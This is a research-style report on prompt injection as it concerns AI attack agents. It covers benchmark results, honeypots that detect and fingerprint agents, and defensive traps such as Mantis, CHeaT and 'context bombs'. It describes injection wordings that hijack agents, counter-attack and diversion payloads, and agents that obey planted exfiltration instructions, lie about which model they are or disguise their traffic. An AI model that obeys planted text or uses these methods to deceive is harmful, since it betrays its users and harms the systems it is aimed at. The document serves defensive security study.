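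David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests that the same fix will work. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type SQL, the database's command language, and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database has already parsed the command, so whatever the visitor types, it treats the text as a name to look up, even if the text is valid SQL.

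A model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. An agent needs the contents of a page to influence what it does next, and an injected instruction is text that influences it in a way the operator didn't want. Filters, markers and training are all attempts to add the missing separation. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

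David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Here the deputy is the attack agent, which has the intruder's tools and any passwords it has stolen, and the target is the one who can trick it.

### Why attack agents are especially exposed

An attack agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction in its target's text, because many of them are useful. Documentation explains how to log in, and error messages identify missing fields. In the Taiwan campaign, the agents found the national guide to single sign-on by following a link in the portal's code. An agent has to judge which instructions serve its goal, and a planted one may look as helpful as the rest. A target can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, for example by displaying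 a false version number, so training a model to disregard injected commands doesn't help in those cases.

An attack agent can also run commands, often on its operator's own machine. David C reasons that an injection can, at worst, do whatever someone with direct access to the agent's tools could do. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025). *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as showing that a malicious web server can hijack a penetration-testing agent through the responses it sends.

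Attack agents often run unsupervised for a long time, as in the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) suggests that even an operator who checks occasionally could miss an injection. Wang gave agents ordinary office tasks and planted an instruction to send a report to an outsider. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini obeyed, they usually did so at the next step after reading the instruction. Some agents running a DeepSeek model finished the legitimate task first and obeyed up to 12 steps after reading it. In both cases, the user could receive the expected result and notice nothing wrong. Wang also measured how far each of GPT-4o-mini's actions strayed from the assigned task and found no clear warning before the harmful step.

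Finally, the operator may have removed safeguards, for instance by retraining an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Retraining can damage behaviour it was not meant to change, so it may also make the model more likely to follow planted text. It doesn't necessarily do so, since refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted text are different behaviours.

### Filters, sub-agents and training

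The simplest filter looks for suspicious phrases in incoming text. David C advises against relying on one, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A better filter uses a second model to judge the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two layers in Claude Code's default mode. One checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks commands that look dangerous. Planted text has to get past both. Intruders who use Claude Code get this protection too, although Anthropic can then see what they are doing.

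A filter also has to check the route the injection takes. Wang tried three defences, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. None stopped any of the injections that arrived in a tool's output or in a web page that one agent summarised for another. One defence put markers around documents, but the injection came in through the responses to tool calls. Another checked the agent's outgoing queries, but the hostile text was in the incoming results. The third scanned whatever the agent wrote to its memory for suspicious keywords, so it missed text that was already in memory before the agent started. Wang had not tailored the injections to evade any of these defences.

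Splitting the work between agents can help, because one agent can read the outside text while another acts. Wang had one agent summarize a poisoned web page and a second agent use the summary. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out the planted instruction in all 40 trials. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek included it every time, and the second agent followed it. Wang also tested mixed pairs of models, but ran only three trials of each combination. Those results suggested that Claude was good at leaving instructions out of a summary but not necessarily at resisting those already in one.

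ARTEX's agents also share their findings through a common graph. The agent that reads the target's pages can keep planted text from the others by leaving it out of its notes, but if it copies the text into the graph, one poisoned page could mislead agents that never visited it.

The third protection is training the model to give its user's instructions priority over anything in a tool's output. A downloaded model keeps the effects of this training, unlike a filter that runs on the developer's servers.

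### The same model can be safe and unsafe

The table shows how many times agents obeyed the planted instruction in Wang's trials without added defences, by the route it took.

| Model | Already in the agent's memory | In a web page summarised by another agent | In a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 36 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 36 |
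| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

DeepSeek's results matter most here because its models were the most common in the ARTEX consoles that Check Point examined. A tester who tried only the memory route would have concluded that DeepSeek Chat was immune. But a target's text normally reaches an attack agent through tool output, and there the model followed the planted instructions in all eight trials. That is a small sample, and a model that followed them 75 percent of the time would still do so in all eight trials about one time in ten. Wang also ran the tests in March 2026 on an older model than the ones attackers use now.

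Whether agents obeyed also depended on what the planted text told them to do. When Wang planted text telling agents to give themselves higher permissions before doing something else, they obeyed in only 2 of 132 trials. Wang thinks this request was too obviously hostile and does not take the result as evidence that the models resist such attacks in general.

### What the developers' figures show

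The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to mislead agents with planted text. From the entries it built a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something seriously harmful, such as leaking private data or destroying files. Anthropic published these results in September 2026, for Claude models without any safeguards specific to prompt injection:

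| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other developers' models, failing within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time. Most of the others failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time. Anthropic excluded models that had been targets in the competitions because entrants had tailored attacks to them, which would have made the comparison unfair.

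Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to prompt injection when it operated a computer through its screen, where 4.1 percent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3 percent for coding and zero for other tool use. Attack agents mostly run commands and read the output, so they work in the settings where this model was hardest to mislead.

Benchmark scores depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. According to the September document, a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still fall for new ones.

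Repeated attempts can also make prompt injection more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

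If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 17.8 percent, attackers would have passed a 78.6 percent success rate after eight attempts. They took 200 attempts to reach that rate, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Someone who plants text in a real system could therefore fail repeatedly against an agent whose average score makes it look easy to mislead.

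Less is public about OpenAI's and Google's models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when hostile text came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a target's text reaches an attack agent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92 percent of the time on an earlier Gray Swan test. Google's newer models seem to be much harder to mislead. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

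All these tests used agents with lawful jobs, so they don't directly measure how often a target could mislead an attack agent. A target might also want something milder than the harms Gray Swan counts, such as wasting the agent's time. That could be easier to achieve, and the benchmark would not record it.

### Attacks that adapt

Most of the low figures come from attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and revises the text until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (late 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat all twelve published defences they tested. Wang reports a success rate of over 90 percent for these attacks.

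Low attack success rates for newer products have not always held up. Testers hired by Anthropic tried 72 scenarios ten times each on Opus 5 in Claude Code's default mode and never succeeded. But *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent in a small sample, using an attack designed for that product.

Adapting an injection takes information and many attempts. Anthropic says that real attackers usually don't know exactly how an agent is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An organisation that plants text for intruders has the same problem, since it sees the agent's requests but not which model produced them or why an injection failed. However, ARTEX and many of the models that run in it are available to download, so a security team can test its text on a similar agent before an intruder arrives. The results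 will be less reliable if the intruder has changed the agent's instructions or uses another model.

### Better resistance protects intruders too

Developers train models to follow the user's instructions over text from tools, mainly to protect people who use email assistants and coding agents. When an intruder runs an attack agent on the same model, the intruder is the user and the target's web page is text from a tool, so the training makes the agent harder for its target to mislead. Pasquini and colleagues see this as a growing problem for decoy systems that rely on prompt injection, because developers increasingly build both models and harnesses to resist injection. The researchers designed their own decoys to work without a successful injection.

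Lawful users and intruders often choose different models, so they don't benefit equally from resistance to planted text. After Claude Opus 5.5 refused the ARTEX operator's work, the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models and may have ended up with an agent that was easier to mislead. For now, planted text probably works better against the cheap models many attackers prefer than against the best closed ones, but that difference will shrink as cheap models improve.

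It would make little sense for developers to leave their models easy to mislead to help defenders, because every lawful agent would stay vulnerable too. A developer has other ways to stop an intruder who uses its own service, but it loses them once the intruder has downloaded an open-weight model. Making open-weight models harder to mislead would therefore remove one of the few ways to interfere with an attack agent that runs on one.

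## Can planted text reveal that an intruder is an AI agent?

Planted text can reveal that an intruder is an AI agent because a model may act on a sentence that a script cannot interpret and a person would normally ignore. Researchers have detected a few suspected agents on the open internet this way. They have also designed decoys that can often identify which model an agent runs on.

### Why a defender wants to know

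One reason is speed. Some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours, so a security team that left an alert until the next morning would be too late. A team might instead cut off suspected agents automatically.

Knowing which model an intruder uses can also help with attribution, because defenders can ask the model's developer to look for the account behind the attack. In a report on detecting attack agents for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) add that a decoy might get an agent to reveal its instructions, and therefore its operator's goals. An unusual combination of model and harness could help link several attacks, though the model's name alone does not identify the attacker, since many groups use DeepSeek.

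Knowing whether an intruder is an AI agent may also help the defender choose a countermeasure. Text meant to halt an agent would not stop a person typing commands. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 21 models with 47 human testers and concluded that decoys still fool AI attackers, but for different reasons than they fool people.

Defenders sometimes don't need to know whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, points out that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so the alarm is valid regardless. The organisation should lock the intruder out either way.

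### Palisade Research's honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one that Palisade Research built to look like a poorly protected server accepting remote logins. They planted text in the login greeting, in the output of common commands and in some files. The text asks the visitor to do something harmless, which may require answering an easy general-knowledge question.

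Before putting the server online, the researchers tested different wordings of the planted text on their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A message that seemed to come from the agent's user worked better than one telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Agents were also more likely to perform a small task than to reveal their instructions. The honeypot therefore sends the task first, and sends the request for instructions only if the visitor complies.

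A person could also answer the planted text as an agent would, so the researchers timed the replies. Their agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so timing helps rule out only people, and the planted text is still needed to rule out bots.

The honeypot ran on ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, Reworr and Volkov gave it sensitive-sounding domain names and had it listed on search engines that hackers use. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which eight looked like possible agents. One visitor followed the planted instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its own instructions. Another complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was probably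 a person.

The count has grown slowly since then. The first two rows come from copies of the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the last row comes from Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

| Date | Interactions | Suspected agents | Suspected agents that also passed the timing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
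| Early 2026 | More than 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The 14 detections probably came from fewer than 14 attackers. In December 2025 Palisade Research traced them to seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten detections. The three confirmed detections came from three different addresses.

### Why did the honeypot find so few?

The simplest explanation is that very few agents attacked servers like these at the time. Even if the test had caught only one agent in every hundred, there would have been about 1,400 agent sessions among the 21 million interactions, or one in 15,000. The researchers do not know what share of agents they missed. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers* listed measuring the test's accuracy as future work.

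We can infer little from this about how common attack agents are now, because even the latest count predates the release of ARTEX in July 2026. We can also infer little about attacks on more valuable targets. A cheap script can try common passwords on millions of servers, so an attacker has little reason to pay for a model to do it. Reworr and Volkov warn that people who attack better-protected systems may use methods their honeypot would not detect.

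The honeypot also cannot detect every use of AI. If a person asks a chatbot for a script and then runs it, no model reads the server's replies. The same is true if an agent launches a script against thousands of machines and reads only a list of successful logins. Other agents may read the planted text and ignore it.

The timing check may also miss agents. It was based on GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons at length before each command could easily take longer than 1.7 seconds. An operator could also add delays. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, delays would slow mass attacks, and an agent that followed the planted text would still count as suspected. Some of the 11 unconfirmed detections may therefore have been slow agents.

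The 21 million figure also counts interactions rather than attackers, and a single address had made more than 156,000 attempts by December 2025. The share of attackers using agents could therefore be higher than 14 in 21 million.

More varied decoys would give a better picture of AI intruders. Cisco Talos showed that a language model can imitate a Linux computer or a smart fridge from a short description, which makes new decoys easy to build. It reported no attacks on these decoys. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitates a server running AI models and uses an adapted version of Palisade's planted-text check. Such a decoy could attract criminals who want free computing power for their own agents.

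### Signs in the intruder's behaviour

A defender can also look for agents without planting any text. LimaCharlie, a security company, says agents work faster than people but slower than scripts, pause irregularly, and change their approach when something fails. Tracebit says they go through everything they can reach without hesitating, even things a careful person might find suspiciously convenient.

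daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises how Mario Candela, a security researcher, used signs like these to identify a suspected agent on a decoy website. The visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes through the anonymity network Tor, switched between several tools, took fake passwords from comments in the page's code and changed strategy partway through. An agent could well behave like this, but so could a skilled person with a few scripts.

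It can be hard for a target to tell why an intruder pauses. LimaCharlie attributes irregular pauses to the model's reasoning, while Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a pause at a decision point may mean a human operator is reviewing the agent's work. Agents can also disguise their behaviour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study of 30 agents, none built for attacks, in which six tried to make their web traffic look human.

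Behavioural signs don't depend on the agent obeying instructions, and watching for them doesn't alert it. But neither LimaCharlie nor Tracebit gives an error rate for the signs it describes, and error rates matter a great deal when agents are rare.

### When an accurate test is mostly wrong

Suppose a million sessions reach a group of decoys, and agents are behind 100 of them. A behavioural test recognises 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other visitors. (All these numbers are invented.)

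The test flags 90 of the 100 agents and 9,999 (1 percent) of the 999,900 other sessions. More than 99 percent of the 10,089 alarms are therefore false.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions run by agents, *s* the share of agents the test recognises and *f* the share of other sessions it wrongly flags, then

P(agent | flagged) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If agents were behind 10 percent of the sessions instead, the same test would flag 90,000 agents and 9,000 other visitors, so 91 percent of its alarms would be correct. A detector that was useless in 2025 could therefore become useful just because more attackers used agents.

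If a defender wrongly labels an intruder an AI agent, someone has still touched a decoy. But the error could lead the defender to choose the wrong countermeasure or overestimate how many attackers use AI.

As long as agents are rare, a test for them needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and planted text seems to provide one. Even if all 14 of Palisade's suspected agents were people or scripts, the test would have wrongly flagged fewer than one interaction in a million.

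Raising an alarm only when two tests agree can also help. If the defender in the example added a second test with the same error rates, and the tests' errors were independent, 81 agents and about 100 other visitors would set off both tests. About 45 percent of the alarms would then be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the same unusual scripts set off both tests.

### Which model and harness?

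Once a defender suspects that an intruder is an AI agent, the next step is to find out what the agent runs on. In the knaithe campaign, Unit 42 learned this from files the attacker had accidentally exposed, but a target normally sees only the requests and commands that reach it.

In *Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require identifying information in exchange for something the agent is trying to get. One seems to hold passwords for a company's equipment. To get them, the agent has to name its model when it connects, then write several short documents, such as a note explaining a planned change. These requests look like an ordinary part of the service and aren't meant to change the agent's task.

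The researchers tested 15 models with seven kinds of attack task. Agents often gave false names, usually those of older models or meaningless placeholders. One agent running Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names over 123 connection attempts. The researchers ignored names that agents commonly borrow and took the first plausible name that remained. This identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent when they took the first name given.

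When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from known models. The table compares these methods with Trace, a system by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay that analyzes only the commands an agent runs.

| Evidence | Candidates | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Name given by the agent | 15 models | 84–90% |
| Writing style alone | 15 models | 45–54% |
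| Name, or writing style if there is no usable name | 15 models | 90–92% |
| Commands alone (Trace) | 7 model families | 98% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7 percent of the time, so writing style does help identify the model. But accuracy fell to as low as 36 percent when the agents were given a kind of task that the samples didn't include. Trace's higher figure comes from an easier test, with one model per family and a single attack scenario, so it doesn't show that commands identify a model better than writing style does.

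Other behaviour can reveal the harness, because harnesses differ in how they hide passwords from the model, how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. Pasquini and colleagues used such differences to identify which of four harnesses was running, and were correct in 92 percent of runs. However, they ran Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5, so the test could not fully separate that harness's effects from the model's.

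The researchers also compared their decoy with an ordinary prompt injection that instructed the agent to report its model. The decoy obtained the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection did so in none of 30. But the agents did send 27 replies to the injection, all of them empty or containing a false name. Planted text can therefore reveal that an agent is present even when it doesn't identify the model. An injection may also give the decoy away, since every agent recognised the planted text as a prompt injection.

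An operator can tell an agent to lie about its model. In a test with six models, agents told to give a false name did so in 92 percent of runs, and identification by name alone fell from 95 to 8 percent. Writing style still identified the right model in 77 percent of these runs. This was better than in the main test, partly because the researchers had writing samples from every model, harness and task. Accepting a name only if they had samples from that model recovered most of the lost accuracy. They did not test false names belonging to models they had samples from, which would be harder to catch.

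That rule would also make it harder to identify new models. In a small trial on the internet, the decoys recorded an attacker that identified its model as DeepSeek-V4.1 and its harness as DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the earlier tests. The researchers could identify it only because they accepted unfamiliar names.

The 90 percent figure applies to sessions already known to come from one of the 15 models. The tests included no people or ordinary scripts, so they don't show how well the decoys distinguish agents from other intruders. They also covered few of the most capable closed models, because most refused to carry out the attacks.

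Attackers can use identification too. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tried to identify which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent from the actions and timings a website records (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026). They warn that a hostile site could use this to choose an injection suited to that model and show it only to agents running it. The visiting agent would have no direct sign that the site had identified it, and a security scanner running a different model would receive a harmless page.

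## Can planted text stop an attack agent?

Detecting an attack agent may not leave enough time to stop it. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Tracebit, which sells decoys, had ten leading models attack a cloud account. The best of them took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and Tracebit's decoys gave about eight minutes' warning. Planted text could stop the agent even if nobody responded in those eight minutes. It has often stopped agents in tests, but all of those tests used practice machines or specially built cloud accounts.

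### Mantis and other early traps

Two research groups published the idea in 2024, when few criminals used AI agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024) built Mantis, which adds fake services to a real machine. One is a file server that lets anyone log in, and another is a login page with an obvious flaw. Both are meant to look easier to break into than the real services.

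Mantis plants its text only after a visitor has exploited a fake service. By then the visitor's intentions are clear, and the researchers noticed that agents were easier to steer once an attack was going well. Text that seemed to help the agent finish its attack worked better than text telling it to ignore earlier instructions. People viewing the service's reply in a browser or terminal would not see the planted text.

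The defender chooses in advance what the text should achieve:

- **Diversion.** The text sends the agent into a fake file system to look for something valuable. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders with promising names, so the search never has to end.
- **Counter-attack.** The text gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this raises legal and ethical concerns.

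The researchers tested Mantis against three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents had 30 rounds to break into each of three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, they succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the agent and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3 percent, and the diversion or counter-attack worked in about 95 percent.

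The easy machines made this a fairer test. On two harder ones, the best agent failed all five attempts even without a defence, so Mantis could not have made a difference there.

Mantis usually failed when the agent never received the planted text. For example, an agent might make a mistake while attacking the fake login page and move on to the real service. Pasquini and colleagues say that agents explored the fake folders "indefinitely", but each run ended after 30 rounds, so they only know that the agents hadn't given up by then.

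The fake file system can also raise the attacker's bill by returning thousands of folder names at once, because the attacker pays for every token the model reads. The extra cost depends on the harness. An agent that kept copying recent results into its prompt cost much more to run than one that summarised them first.

In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024) describe a wider range of methods, with 11 strategies and 28 techniques for preventing, detecting or delaying an attack. They wrote more than 10,000 test prompts, each with text planted in something a penetration tester might read, such as a web page or a configuration file, and checked how four models responded.

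The best combination of technique and location worked at least 90 percent of the time on every model. The average success rate across all combinations ranged from 55 percent on Llama 3.1 to 77 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures come from single exchanges with a model, so they show that planted text can mislead an agent at one step but not that it would stop a whole attack.

The texts worked less well on HackingBuddyGPT, which asks its model only for the next command. The other three tools also had the model summarise its findings, so false information could get into the agent's notes. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected future attack agents to keep such notes because they help with long tasks, and ARTEX now does.

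### False information instead of instructions

The same researchers developed these ideas into a tool called CHeaT, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques grouped into six tactics. Only one of the 15 needs prompt injection. Most of the rest give the agent false information and let it draw the wrong conclusion.

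Defenders can plant a false log entry suggesting that the owner has already fixed every known flaw, or a false version number that sends the agent after a famous vulnerability that isn't there. Models tend to pursue famous vulnerabilities, probably because their training data contains so many tutorials about them. Defenders can also plant text that a model and a person read differently, or text on a forbidden subject so that the agent's guardrails stop it.

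Several techniques exploit the tested agents' tendency to follow one lead to the end before trying another. When the researchers gave PentestGPT a file server with one enticing folder that contained 250 more, each nested inside the last, it reached the bottom in all 20 trials. In another test, they planted files that referred to one another in a circle. PentestGPT kept rereading them. After three rounds it began to hallucinate hidden files, and after eight it had invented passwords.

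False leads also distract agents from real ones. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks. The researchers started the list with one obviously good task, logging in with a working password, and then added worthless ones. After they had added about 60, the models chose the good one only about 20 percent of the time, even though the list was well within the amount of text they could process.

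To test a complete defence, the researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, three times with ten of CHeaT's traps on each machine and three times without any. They reported that the agent never got into a protected machine.

That slightly overstates the evidence, because the agent also failed to get into four of the machines when they had no traps. On the other seven, it exploited the entry point in 14 of 21 unprotected runs and none of the 21 protected ones, which is still a large effect. But not all 14 successes were complete break-ins. On one machine, the agent took full control in all three unprotected runs even though it never found a way in, so the testers must have started it at each stage separately.

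Adding prompt injection to the traps generally made them less effective. Models often recognised the injected instruction as manipulation and became suspicious of the text around it, though injection did help some traps, such as those meant to change the agent's goal. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded that false information was likely to stay useful longer than injection, as models get better at resisting injected instructions.

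False information can also hinder the attacker after the attack. According to He and colleagues, an agent misled by CHeaT reports incorrect findings to its operator, who may then waste time on them.

### Text that makes a model refuse

In *Context Bombs* (July 2026), Tracebit tried to stop agents by triggering their own guardrails. A context bomb is a short text about a forbidden subject, hidden in a decoy. The decoy raises an alarm when the agent reads it, and the text is meant to make the model refuse to continue.

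A refusal can halt the whole attack because it leaves the harness with no command to run. A filter on the model provider's servers can also halt it by returning an error. Retrying may not help, because the planted text stays in the record that the harness sends with each call.

Tracebit mostly avoided texts about hacking, since any agent that had reached the decoy was evidently willing to hack. The most effective subjects differed between American and Chinese models because developers and providers forbid different things. Texts about dangerous biology worked best on the American models. Chinese-language texts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese models, which Tracebit ran through Chinese providers.

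Text about a forbidden subject that made a model refuse when shown alone often had no effect during an attack, after the model had read tens of thousands of tokens about other things. Tracebit therefore screened candidate texts by hiding them in a small simulated cloud account and giving agents routine maintenance work there. It used the best ones in the main test and found that adding ordinary prompt injection, such as a note marked urgent for AI agents, often made them more effective.

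The main test used a cloud account with about 300 resources, set up to look like a company's, with deliberate mistakes that opened ten attack paths. The paths ranged from collecting stray passwords to rewriting permissions to make the agent an administrator. Each agent started with a low-level key and was told to act as a security tester, explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and avoid notice where it could.

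| Result, averaged over five models | No decoy | Decoy with context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% |
| Full compromise (administrator access and a lasting foothold) | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The two American models were the most capable attackers and also the most affected. Tracebit highlighted different measures for different models, so not all the rows below are comparable.

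| Model | Measure | No decoy | Decoy with context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

Tracebit scored 152 runs across both conditions, as Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* also reports, so each model had only about 15 runs in each condition. The zero for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't rule out occasional success. A model that still gained administrator access in one run out of ten would fail 15 times in a row about a fifth of the time.

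The choice of texts may also have inflated the results. Tracebit published the texts that still worked in the main test account. If it used the same runs to choose the texts and to measure their effect, some of them may have done well by chance.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the account had no decoys in one condition and a decoy with planted text in the other. Some agents might also have wasted time on a decoy without planted text. Testing that as a third condition would have separated the two effects.

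It is also unclear how well the results apply to the DeepSeek models that many ARTEX operators use. If a provider's filter stopped the agent in Tracebit's test, the same text might fail against an attacker's downloaded copy of the model. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that a context bomb can't trigger guardrails that a model doesn't have.

An organisation's own agents could read a context bomb too. Tracebit suggests choosing subjects that affect models the organisation doesn't use. It also argues that an agent with a specific job is less likely to find the decoy than an intruder that reads every stored password. To avoid alarming employees, Tracebit encodes the text in a form that models readily decode but people probably won't. It began selling context bombs as part of its decoys the same week it published the study.

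### Traps that waste time and money

In October, Tracebit expanded the meaning of "context bomb" to include traps that deceive an agent without making it refuse. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 runs that tested nine such techniques on seven models. Each model had about ten runs with each technique, ten with all nine together and ten with none. The agents had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining higher permissions.

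This time, the account contained ordinary decoys even in the runs where Tracebit added no other traps. The agents reached at least one objective in 70 of those 71 runs, so the decoys did almost nothing to stop them. This makes it more likely that the planted text, rather than the decoy around it, caused most of the effect in July.

With all nine techniques in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. Tracebit excluded refusals and blocks by model providers from the results, so guardrails don't explain the drop.

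Some of the techniques only delay the agent. In one, the agent finds encrypted material that it can crack, one stage after another. GLM 5.3 took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective with this trap and 4 minutes without it, but it succeeded in all ten runs either way. Another trap offers a slow recovery service that keeps the agent waiting and retrying.

A fake security report was much better at keeping agents from reaching their objectives. It claimed that the account's real targets were decoys, and some agents believed it and stopped early. Four of the models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without added traps, but in only 2 of 40 when the fake report was the only trap added.

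Tracebit had found this weakness in June, when it told some agents that they might encounter deception. According to Tracebit, the warning cut the rate of full compromise from 20 to 3 percent. Cox wrote in July that defenders couldn't use this because they don't write the attacker's prompts. The fake report gets around that problem by putting the warning where the agent will read it.

The combined traps stopped those four models completely, in 40 runs out of 40. The other three had succeeded in every run without added traps, and some of them still did fairly well:

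- GLM 5.3 reached an objective in 2 of 10 runs.
- Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10.
- OpenAI's Astra did so in 8 of 10.

Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and Astra's result fits this. The traps still cut the objectives Astra completed from 2.4 to 1.1 per run. Its average run also grew from 9 to 81 minutes, but that includes time Astra spent exploring after reaching an objective. Defenders would therefore not have had 72 extra minutes to prevent the first one.

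The early minutes better show how long the traps delay agents. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs without added traps and in none of the 70 runs with all nine. Tracebit describes this comparison as exploratory.

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91 percent, measured by the average number of objectives completed per run, which fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs with any success fell less, from 99 to 19 percent. The second measure is probably more useful to a company protecting one important database, since a single success may be enough.

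Tracebit also calculated that the traps made each objective 23 times as expensive, raising the average model cost per objective from $1.33 to $31.10. This excludes GPT-5.6 Cyber, for which it lacked complete records. Most of the increase came from models achieving far fewer objectives, since each run cost only 1.6 to 3.9 times as much. Astra's cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run, and from about $2.30 to about $20 per objective.

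Even $31 is very little to pay for access to a company's data, and an attacker using a stolen key doesn't pay it. The expense matters more to criminals who try thousands of targets and expect most attempts to fail. Tracebit considers stopping the agent from reaching its objectives more valuable than wasting the attacker's money, because some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts at once.

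### Will the agent read the text in time?

Planted text can prevent serious harm only if the agent reads it before doing that harm. The share of attacks in which it does so is the share of agents that read the text in time multiplied by the share of those agents that it stops. A text that stops 90 percent of the agents that read it in time would prevent serious harm in 86 percent of attacks if 95.9 percent of agents read it in time, but in only 45 percent if half of them did.

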